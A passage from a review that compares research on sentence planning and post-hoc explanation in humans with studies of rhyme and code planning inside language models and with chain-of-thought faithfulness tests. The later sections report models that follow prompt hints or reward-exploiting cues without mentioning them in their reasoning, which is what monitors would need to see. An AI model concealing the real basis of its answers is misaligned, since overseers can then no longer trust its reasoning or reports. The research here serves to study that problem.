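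Wheeldon and Konopka review several later tests of other explanations for this delay. The delay disappeared when participants merely listed the pictures, which counts against the idea that it came from grouping pictures that moved together. It also occurred when the verbs varied, which counts against the idea that the short phrase was easier because the same verb always followed it. A Japanese speaker who wants to say "the cup above the hat is blue" has to begin with the equivalent of "above the hat", which is not what the sentence is about. Each additional noun in that opening phrase still delayed speech by about 50 milliseconds, so speakers had to prepare the phrase that grammar put first, even if it was only a side detail. In 2022 Li, Ferreira and Gollan found the same phrase-sized planning in bilingual speakers, in both of their languages.

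Verbs are harder to reconcile with the idea that people plan strictly in order, because the verb determines what else a sentence needs, and in Japanese it comes last. Momma, Slevc and Phillips (2015), in *The Timing of Verb Selection in Japanese Sentence Production*, used the fact that people choose a word more slowly while they see another word with a similar meaning. Their 24 participants described pictures with words printed across them, such as a picture of someone petting a cat with the verb for "rub". Japanese lets speakers leave out the subject, so the sentence was "cat pet". If people select the verb before they say "cat", "rub" should delay the word "cat".

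The distractor delayed speech by about 27 milliseconds. But when the sentence began with a subject, as in "dog howl" with the distractor "cry", there was no delay. The same distractors had slowed people down in both sets of pictures when they named only the action, and had no effect when they named only the animal or object. Momma and colleagues conclude that speakers select a verb before its object but not necessarily before its subject, which fits the closer grammatical tie between verb and object. The evidence is not strong. The experiment used only 12 pictures of each kind, and the difference between the two sentence types fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis of average times (p = 0.054) and well short in a more cautious one (p = 0.14). The spread of response times did differ significantly between the two types.

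### What speakers look at

A delay before speech shows that something took longer, but not what the speaker was attending to. Griffin and Bock (2000), in *What the Eyes Say About Speaking*, therefore tracked people's eyes while they described pictures of simple events. Other participants looked at the same pictures for a task without speech, such as finding the person or thing acted upon.

According to *Linear incrementality in focus and accentuation processing during sentence production*, neither group preferred any part of the picture for about the first 300 milliseconds. After that, people who were going to speak looked at whatever they would name as the subject, while people searching for the target of the action looked at the target. The speakers then looked at the other elements in the order they mentioned them, starting less than a second before naming each one. Their gaze still followed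 the order of mention when the picture was mirrored, the roles were swapped or the sentence structure was changed.

Griffin and Bock saw this as support for Wundt. People seem to grasp the event as a whole, choose a starting point that suits it and only then look up the words one at a time. Paul was therefore closer to the truth about the words themselves. The evidence for Wundt is weakest in the first 300 milliseconds. If people look at nothing in particular then, they may be taking in the whole event, or they may not have found anything yet. Wheeldon and Konopka consider it an open question what speakers extract from that initial scan. They also cite experiments in which a conspicuous figure was more likely to become the subject of the sentence, as Paul's theory would predict, though mostly when the event was hard to make out.

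Konopka (2025), in *Scope of Message Planning*, asked how much detail a speaker's initial grasp of a message contains. In one picture, a tailor cuts a dress. Other versions add a second dress, so the speaker has to say "The tailor is cutting the long dress" or "the dress with sleeves". The first four words are always the same, and English grammar doesn't require speakers to think about sleeves before saying "tailor". Even so, the complexity of the last phrase strongly affected when people started to speak and where they looked beforehand. Konopka concludes that an early message includes at least basic information about what comes at the end, so people do not plan the message strictly from left to right, even if they find the words for it in that order.

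### Sums with and without a deadline

In all the experiments above, speakers describe something they can see and have no conclusion to reach. Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production*, instead had people solve addition problems such as 21 + 66 and say the result in a fixed form. One group said only "Eighty-seven", another "Eighty-seven is the answer", and a third "The answer is eighty-seven". The words "The answer is" are the same for any sum, so a speaker in the third group could say them at once and do the arithmetic in the meantime.

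Without a deadline, people didn't take that opportunity. On problems that required no carrying, the three groups started after 2,299, 2,307 and 2,281 milliseconds on average, so the sum's position in the sentence made no difference. Ferreira and Swets also varied the difficulty of the two columns separately, counting a column as hard if its digits totaled more than 5. A hard tens column delayed speech by about 200 milliseconds and a hard ones column by about 270. Problems with carrying took between 3.1 and 3.9 seconds. Once people had started, they said the sentence at about the same speed whether the problem was easy or hard. They probably had both digits before they said "The".

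In a second experiment, 50 new participants all used the form "The answer is eighty-seven". They had to start talking before a loud beep, which sounded after a bar on the screen had shrunk for two to four seconds. The problem stayed visible while they spoke. On the same problems as before, they started after only 634 milliseconds and still gave the right answer 96 per cent of the time. In other experiments people need about 600 milliseconds just to read a single word aloud, so these participants could hardly have started sooner.

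The work had moved into the sentence, as the extra time for a hard ones column shows:

| Extra time for a hard ones column | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | 274 ms | 26 ms |
| During "The answer is" | 13 ms | 42 ms |
| During the tens word ("eighty") | 3 ms | 89 ms |

The table leaves out the final digit, because "three" and "seven" take different times to say anyway. With a deadline, only about a sixth of the extra time came before the first word. People stretched the opening words and then the "eighty" while they finished the sum. The sentences took about half a second longer to say than without a deadline, but people finished them about a second sooner after the problem appeared. So people in the first experiment had waited because they preferred to, not because they couldn't talk and calculate at the same time.

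Ferreira and Swets treat the remaining 26 milliseconds as important evidence. The ones digit is the last word of the sentence, and its difficulty still affected when people began to speak, so even under pressure they must have planned something about the end. How much they planned is less clear. Many people add the ones column first, as they learned to at school, and may have started on it but begun to speak before working out the digit. The opening words took longer when either column was hard, which suggests that people often didn't have the digit yet. Ferreira and Swets mainly conclude that speakers adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the situation, and that the mind's machinery doesn't fix this distance.

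The form of the answer can also influence how people calculate it. An earlier study by Brysbaert, Noël and Fias (1998), which inspired these experiments, used problems like 21 + 4, whose answer is "twenty-five" in French and "five-and-twenty" in Dutch. French speakers answered 56 milliseconds faster when the 21 came first, and Dutch speakers 51 milliseconds faster when the 4 came first. The difference disappeared when both groups typed the answer in numerals, which have the same order in both languages. People apparently prefer to work out a number in the order in which they will say it, so planning the form of an answer isn't always clearly separate from reaching it.

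The experiments suggest that speakers prepare sounds a word or a phrase ahead, choose words about a phrase ahead, and often have an outline of the whole message for a simple sentence. All these spans can change. In a Dutch experiment that Ferreira and Swets describe, people who answered a question as fast as they could began speaking once they had prepared the first word and any unstressed words attached to it. When the experimenters told them to prepare carefully, the complexity of the whole sentence determined when they began. According to Konopka, time pressure and a second mental task both shorten the span. Wheeldon and Konopka report a longer span in Russian, which allows more word orders, than in English. But almost all of this evidence comes from single sentences, usually about a picture, so it doesn't show how far ahead someone plans an argument several pages long.

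### Whether people know why they chose

A person can decide something before speaking and then give the real reasons for the decision, so early planning does not make an explanation false. *Telling More Than We Can Know* by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) is the most influential sceptical work on the separate question of whether people's explanations are true.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and practically everyone denied that it was a reason when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, participants memorised a list of word pairs, which for some of them included "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Cues like this one,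 which was meant to prompt the answer "Tide", roughly doubled the chance of a related answer. People explained that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson also retell an older experiment by Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and participants had to tie them together. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and many of them solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third said this had helped. One participant, a psychology professor, reported an image of monkeys swinging through trees.

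According to Nisbett and Wilson, people in such situations infer what caused their behaviour from common beliefs about why anyone would behave like that, rather than observing the cause. This would explain why outsiders who only read a description of an experiment often gave the same reasons as the people who took part. It also means an explanation can be correct if the common belief happens to fit the case.

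Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The shoppers may have compared the fabric and liked the last pair best because they handled it last. "It felt softer" would then be a true report of their impression. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of these experiments gave each participant only one version of the situation. An experimenter can compare two groups and see that a cue doubled the number of people who said Tide, but a participant can't make that comparison.

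Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this objection by changing the outcome of the choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and had them point to the more attractive one. The experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even on a generous count that included suspicions they voiced later.

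Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers rated these explanations for detail, emotion and certainty, and found no significant difference from explanations of real choices. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wore none, so he must have made up this reason afterwards. Other people mentioned something that was true only of the face they had originally picked, which suggests that they still remembered part of their real reason.

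The experiment shows that confident, detailed reasons are poor evidence that those reasons came before the choice, since people give them just as readily for a choice they never made. It does not show that ordinary explanations are usually false, because choosing between two strangers' faces involves little that anyone could put into words, and nothing depends on the result. The difficulty of telling which came first also arises in theory when two orders of writing give the same text with the same probability, because readers can't tell from the text which order was used.

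Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the sceptics in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) with an account of when such reports can be trusted. People can report what they are paying attention to, or what is still in short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in their head can say "six times four is twenty-four, carry the two" along the way, because they are thinking of these numbers anyway. But someone who is asked "Why did you pick that pair?" may never have noticed the reason, or may have forgotten it, and then they have to guess. People can also say little about steps that have become automatic through practice.

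Ericsson and Simon also separated thinking aloud from explaining. Thinking aloud means only voicing thoughts as they come, while explaining requires a person to look for reasons and connections, which can change the thinking. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this prediction by combining the results of 94 studies. People who thought aloud did about as well on their tasks as people who worked in silence, while people who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better. Thinking aloud can therefore leave the work undistorted, but even a good record of it can omit a lot, including why one thought led to the next.

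### How far the comparison with models goes

The experiments with sums show that a speaker who produces words strictly in order can work out the last word before saying the first. They also suggest a way to test models. Researchers could keep the opening words the same, vary the difficulty of the conclusion, and look for the point at which the difficulty begins to have an effect. People can have an outline of a message while still lacking most of the words, so early traces of a model's later text don't necessarily mean that its answer is settled.

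A person, however, can work silently for two seconds and finish a sum before speaking, while an ordinary left-to-right model has only one pass before its first token. Writing "The answer is" first doesn't allow the model a longer chain of hidden steps. So the fact that people had the whole sum before they spoke is no reason to expect the same of a model.

Planning is also measured less directly in people than in models. Researchers average speech onset times and gaze over many trials, so an average delay of 26 milliseconds could come from a little planning on every trial or a lot of planning on a few. *Cognitive constraints on advance planning of sentence intonation* presents eye tracking as a way around the limits of onset times, but a person can look at a dress without having decided what to say about it. In a model, researchers can test a suspected plan more directly by changing the model's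 activations.

None of the speech experiments had people argue aloud for a conclusion. The closest had participants give a sum in the form "The answer is eighty-seven", which contains no reasoning. Those who had the sum ready before they spoke had already calculated it. A model that has its answer early may also have calculated it, but the steps it then prints could be a textbook method it never used.

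Written reasoning most resembles thinking aloud when the problem is too long for one pass, and is more like the stocking interviews when the answer is easy or already fixed. But people who think aloud report thoughts they would have had anyway, and a model's sentences may not relate to its activations in the same way. The model learned to write such sentences from human texts, which include explanations like the one about the earrings, and from later training that may reward a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it.

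## Plans found inside models that write left to right

A model that writes one token at a time can still choose a word before it starts a sentence and then write towards it, much as the speakers in Ferreira and Swets's experiment had worked out a sum before they said "The". To test this, researchers need texts in which a late word limits what can come before it. Many have used rhyming couplets, because the first line determines the sound that the second must end on.

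### The carrot and the rabbit

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised, writing a line that made sense and choosing a rhyme only at the last word. It could instead have planned the line, with "rabbit" in its activations from the start and the other words chosen to lead up to it.

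The researchers used a second network, called a transcoder, to break the activations into features, which are patterns that each stand for roughly one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line-break token after "grab it", before the model had written any words of its own. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The new line also dropped the comparison ("was like"), so the planned word had influenced the words before it. When they injected a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

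*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) collects the details needed to judge this result. Anthropic's researchers tried the same change at each token of the prompt, and it affected the last word only when made at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. This shows that the model can write towards a word it is given, but not how often it picks one itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the experiment from start to finish, because both the model and the transcoder are private.

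### A definition of planning that a model can fail

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted a definition that would work for any text. Suppose a model is about to write one token and will write another, the target, some way further on. A feature at an earlier position counts as a plan for the target if it passes two tests:

1. Future-token encoding: when the researchers translate the feature's direction, w, into vocabulary, the target is among the tokens it promotes most.
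2. Precursor influence: when they subtract a multiple of that direction from the activations, h → h − αw, and let the model continue, the next token changes, at least one token between it and the target changes, and the target disappears from the output.

If a feature encodes the target but only has an effect right before the model writes it, the model is improvising. Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" if the target already appears in the prompt, since the model may be copying it, or if the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

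They applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and gave it the carrot line. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both tests at any point in the line. One group of features responded to the sounds in "grab it" and another to the compulsion in "had to", and together they seem to have produced "habit" only just before the model wrote it. Claude and Gemma both wrote acceptable couplets, apparently by different methods.

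On short programming exercises, the same small model sometimes did plan. One exercise was to sort a list of pairs by their second value, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from zero. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature on an earlier token already promoted the "1" that came eight tokens later. With that feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In another exercise, the model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, for which there is a formula:

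$$T(n)=\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}$$

Just before the model opened the first bracket, a feature was already promoting the "2" in the last factor. Suppressing the feature made the model write a function that calls itself instead of using the formula, and the result was wrong.

Nainani and colleagues tested 60 exercises that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and drew no conclusion about the other 36. Nothing about the exercises explained which method the model used. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still planned, but sometimes towards the wrong token. In the exercise on tetrahedral numbers, it had a second plan, for a minus sign, and it wrote the correct formula when the researchers suppressed that plan.

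The definition misses plans that leave the next token unchanged. It may also wrongly count a feature as a plan when removing that feature damages the model's programming in general, as long as the output still looks like a program.

### Whether the words in between lead up to the plan

A model that has its last word ready may still do nothing to prepare for it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, therefore distinguish forward planning, which represents the goal at an earlier position, from backward planning, which uses that representation to choose the words in between. They tested both in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a method that needs no transcoder. To turn a rhyme in "-ing" into one in "-ight", they changed the activations h at a single token near the end of the first line:

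$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{ight}}-\bar h_{\text{ing}})$$

Each barred term is the average activation at that token over 85 first lines with the same rhyme. Researchers call this intervention steering. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In that example, both the middle and the end of the line changed, but the new middle doesn't necessarily suit the new rhyme any better. Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model complete what remained. If the model had built the line to rhyme with "brick", it should complete a fragment like "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" unusually often. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. Lines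 written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two similar conditions. A representation must cause the model to write a particular word or concept later, and to write a context that the word fits. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this doesn't meet the second condition, backward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

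The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest always continued with "a". Only the largest reliably wrote "an" when the coming noun required it, as "accountant" does. In the larger models, "accountant" features were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had got the article wrong. When the researchers froze all the other features, the effect shrank considerably, so the "accountant" features must work mostly through others that select the article.

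The same models did less well with couplets. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines departed from the original wording earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling.

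But the new words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, then had the model finish each while they kept steering it. It produced the new rhyme equally often for both lines. The features active during writing suggest that the ending has little effect on how the model starts the second line, and that the model retrieves the rhyme from the first line only near the end. In a minority of couplets, the largest model had a feature for a particular word active slightly early, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night", which looks like a plan for a phrase.

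Hanna and Ameisen's result seems to contradict that of Maar and colleagues, but the two tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any hint of the rhyme had to come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which may have masked a slight advantage in the wording. These models most likely prepare their rhymes, but weakly.

Models also seem to plan a sound more than a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models to end a line in "light" rather than "night", or the reverse. This changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than steering could achieve by changing the rhyme.

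### When a model holds information it doesn't use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) is the most direct check of Anthropic's line-break result on open models. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line using only the activations at the line break. The probes worked in all three model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, and the signal was strongest in the largest models. The rhyme word was eight tokens away on average. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the activations at the line break held information specific to the rhyme.

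Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used it. They took pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the "fear" version, saved its activations at one token, and put them in place of the corresponding activations in the "fright" version. If the model relies on that token for its rhyme, the second line should now rhyme with "fear". This technique is called activation patching. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in every layer:

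| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In its lower layers, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, control passed to the line break, mostly through five attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position to another. The exact rates are uncertain because each is based on 100 samples from only five pairs of lines, but this uncertainty matters little given the large gap between 67 per cent for Gemma-3-27B and at most 7 per cent for the other 13 models.

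In the other models, a probe can find the rhyme at the line break even if the model doesn't use it, because each token's activations gather information from earlier tokens. The activations at the line break therefore include the sound of "fright". But when the model writes its rhyme, it can attend directly to "fright", in which case replacing the copy at the line break has no effect.

Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap in a test with stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the last token of the prompt. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases and usually kept the original. A probe can succeed simply because the text is predictable.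 Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the later numbers even though the model needs no plan to write them.

Patching has limits too, because a model may store the same information twice. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in Gemma3 27B from reading only the line break or only the last word of the first line, the model still rhymed and prepared its rhymes well. Rhyming broke down only when they blocked both. So a failed patch at one position doesn't prove that the model never uses the information there.

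Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in the models they tested, while Ma and Rui find a planning site at the line break in only one of theirs. Their measurements largely agree. In both studies, changing the activations at the last word of the first line usually redirected the rhyme, while changing them at the line break did so in only a few models, including Gemma2 9B, which only Maar and colleagues tested. The two teams disagree about what counts as a plan. Replacing the activations of "fright" with those of "fear" is close to giving the model a different prompt, so one would expect a new rhyme even from a model that improvises. The better evidence for planning in the smaller models is that their lines still hint at the rhyme after the first line is removed.

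Jacopin tried to reproduce the line-break effect in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find it. Replacing all the activations at the line break shifted the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. When Jacopin injected a word's feature there, that word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme didn't change. Injecting the feature immediately before the last word could shift the rhyme, but random features also had most of their influence there, so the position where injection works best is weak evidence of where a model chooses its rhyme. Jacopin reads the result as a limit on how far Anthropic's finding extends, not as a refutation. The models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and without Anthropic's tools Jacopin had to select features by the words they promote, which may have missed features that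 represent a plan.

### How much this says about reasoning

A rhyme is mostly a matter of form. No fact makes "rabbit" a more correct ending than "habit", and a poem isn't an argument for its last word. A model that has planned its rhyme therefore hasn't settled on a conclusion, although the planned word can affect what the line is about.

The programming results come closer. The "1" in the sorting exercise depends on the task, but the model could take it almost directly from the words "second value" in the instructions. In the exercise on tetrahedral numbers, the planned "2" was part of a formula, and without it the model switched to another method. That looks like an early choice of method, not just of layout. But the model still had to write out the rest of the formula, and the program's output depended on all of it.

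Only the short-answer tests involve a conclusion in the ordinary sense. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and had it continue from "Now there", so that it had to write "is" or "are" before the number. Steering at the question mark towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead, the model never answered "1", so the wrong verb alone doesn't explain the wrong number. The steering must have changed something like the answer itself before the model wrote any of its reply.

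This was a favourable example. Over the whole set of questions, steering changed the number in 9 per cent of cases in one direction and never in the other. The subtraction is also easy enough to fit into one pass, and theory predicts that a model can have its answer early in such cases. A model can have the number without planning with it. Small Qwen3 models could do such sums but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so the answer had no effect on the verb before it.

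None of these experiments put a chain of reasoning between the plan and its target. The gap was a few words in the short answers and about a line in the poems. Maar and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism explains why models write arguments for a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. That is plausible, but such a model doesn't need a stored plan, because it can look back at the suggestion at every step, as most of the open models look back at "fright".

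The weak results for open models may not hold for the strongest current ones. In the Qwen3 family, planning increased with model size, and Hanna and Ameisen expect more planning in models trained by reinforcement learning. Ordinary training supplies the correct previous words at every position, so a model that writes "a" instead of "an" never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own text and can lose the reward if it prepares badly for the ending.

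To show that a model had settled on an answer before reasoning towards it, researchers would have to change that answer inside the model before it writes the first step, as Anthropic did with the planned rhyme "rabbit", and see whether the steps and the final answer both change to match.

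## Tests of whether written reasoning produces the answer

A left-to-right model can plan a rhyme before it writes the line, but this doesn't show whether the steps it writes before an answer help produce that answer. To find out, researchers change something between the question and the answer and observe the effect. The first tests changed only text, so they work on any model, while later ones changed the model's activations.

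### A cause the model doesn't mention

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts to influence models' answers. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). This pattern made models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but the reasoning they wrote gave other grounds for (A) and didn't mention the pattern. Because the researchers had added the pattern themselves, they knew that a complete explanation would have to include it.

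The test detects an omission, but it can't show whether the steps the model did write had any effect.

### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model, which wrote about four sentences before answering a multiple-choice question. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence, or removed all of it, and had the model answer immediately. In the corruption test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

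In one question, 30 per cent of a population owned a television and 24 per cent of those owners had at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20, it calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent, so its answer depended on the reasoning in this case.

The two scores in the table are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake:

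| Task | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

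Removing all the reasoning changed fewer than 10 per cent of answers on school science, but more than 60 per cent on algebra. Theory predicts this difference if a model can work out the science answers in a single pass but not the algebra answers. On LogiQA, the reasoning steps changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, which shows that reasoning can determine an answer without improving it.

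How much the reasoning affects the answer also depends on the model. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the largest model. They also found that, on sums of 2 to 16 numbers, models gave the same answer with and without written reasoning more often as the models got larger and the sums got easier.

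Two further tests checked whether the model used the text in hidden ways. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't raise accuracy, so the extra tokens alone didn't help the model. Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, which is evidence against the model encoding hidden information in its choice of words. Both results come from a 2023 model and may not hold for later models trained extensively in reasoning.

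An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. If a model's working contains "7 × 8 = 54" and it still gives the correct result, it may have corrected the mistake, as a user would want, but the test counts this as ignoring the reasoning. If the model gives the same answer after its reasoning is cut short, it could have answered without the missing steps, but it may still have used them when it wrote them out.

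### How often reasoning models mention a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues repeated the biased-prompt test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. They also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hint but mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

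*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint. For a given question, every hint pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. In these cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7 per cent of the time for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used per token explained almost none of the difference between models.

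DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its score in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have been a later version, and the criteria for counting an acknowledgement differed. A comparison of two ways of grading the same responses shows that these criteria matter a great deal. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, while the other searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

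| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

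With the professor hint, the results could show a serious problem or almost none, depending on the judge. A phrase search counts "the professor says B" as an acknowledgement even if the reasoning then claims to reach B independently, whereas when Claude was the judge, it had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Single percentages from such tests are therefore a poor basis for comparing models across studies.

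It also matters which text the overseer sees. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers to the user did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so this gap need not be the systematic suppression that Young describes.

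Reasoning training seems to help overall. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models. Outsiders depend largely on what developers publish about the newest commercial systems. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), none of the leading developers reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish some results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include any in its safety reports.

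### Leaving something out and making something up

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model that omits a hint may still have given real reasons for its answer, because a network combines many influences at once and a few sentences cannot describe them all.

The researchers repeated the usual hint test on three small models without special reasoning training, and at least 80 per cent of the responses that followed a hint didn't mention it. Then they replaced the reasoning in those responses with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so some of the reasoning that failed the hint test still affected the answers.

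They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the reasoning. Write p(x, c) for the probability of the hinted option given question x and reasoning c, and add a subscript h for the versions with the hint:

$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\qquad \text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint to the question but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out of the question but insert the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. In an invented example, option B has a probability of 0.10 at first, 0.30 with only the hint added, and 0.45 with only the reasoning replaced. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.35. If the reasoning did not affect the answer, the indirect effect would be zero. With the professor's hint, it was clearly above zero for all three models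 on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

This is good evidence that a hint can influence the answer through such reasoning. But an overseer who reads a relevant argument for B can't tell that the model looked for one because a professor had recommended B.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and found that, for one model, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent. They infer that a single response often lacks room to mention the hint. But if each response independently had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would still be about 89 per cent (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A monitor normally reads only the response the model acts on. Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions of a hint,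 although the results held when they kept only responses without any of the hint's words.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

All these tests infer from the text what happened inside the model. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in the activations before the first step and then tried to change it. They used five small models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and four kinds of yes-or-no question:

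- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima
- whether a statement about the order of three objects fits the clues
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible

The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon. They averaged these over the training questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

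$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

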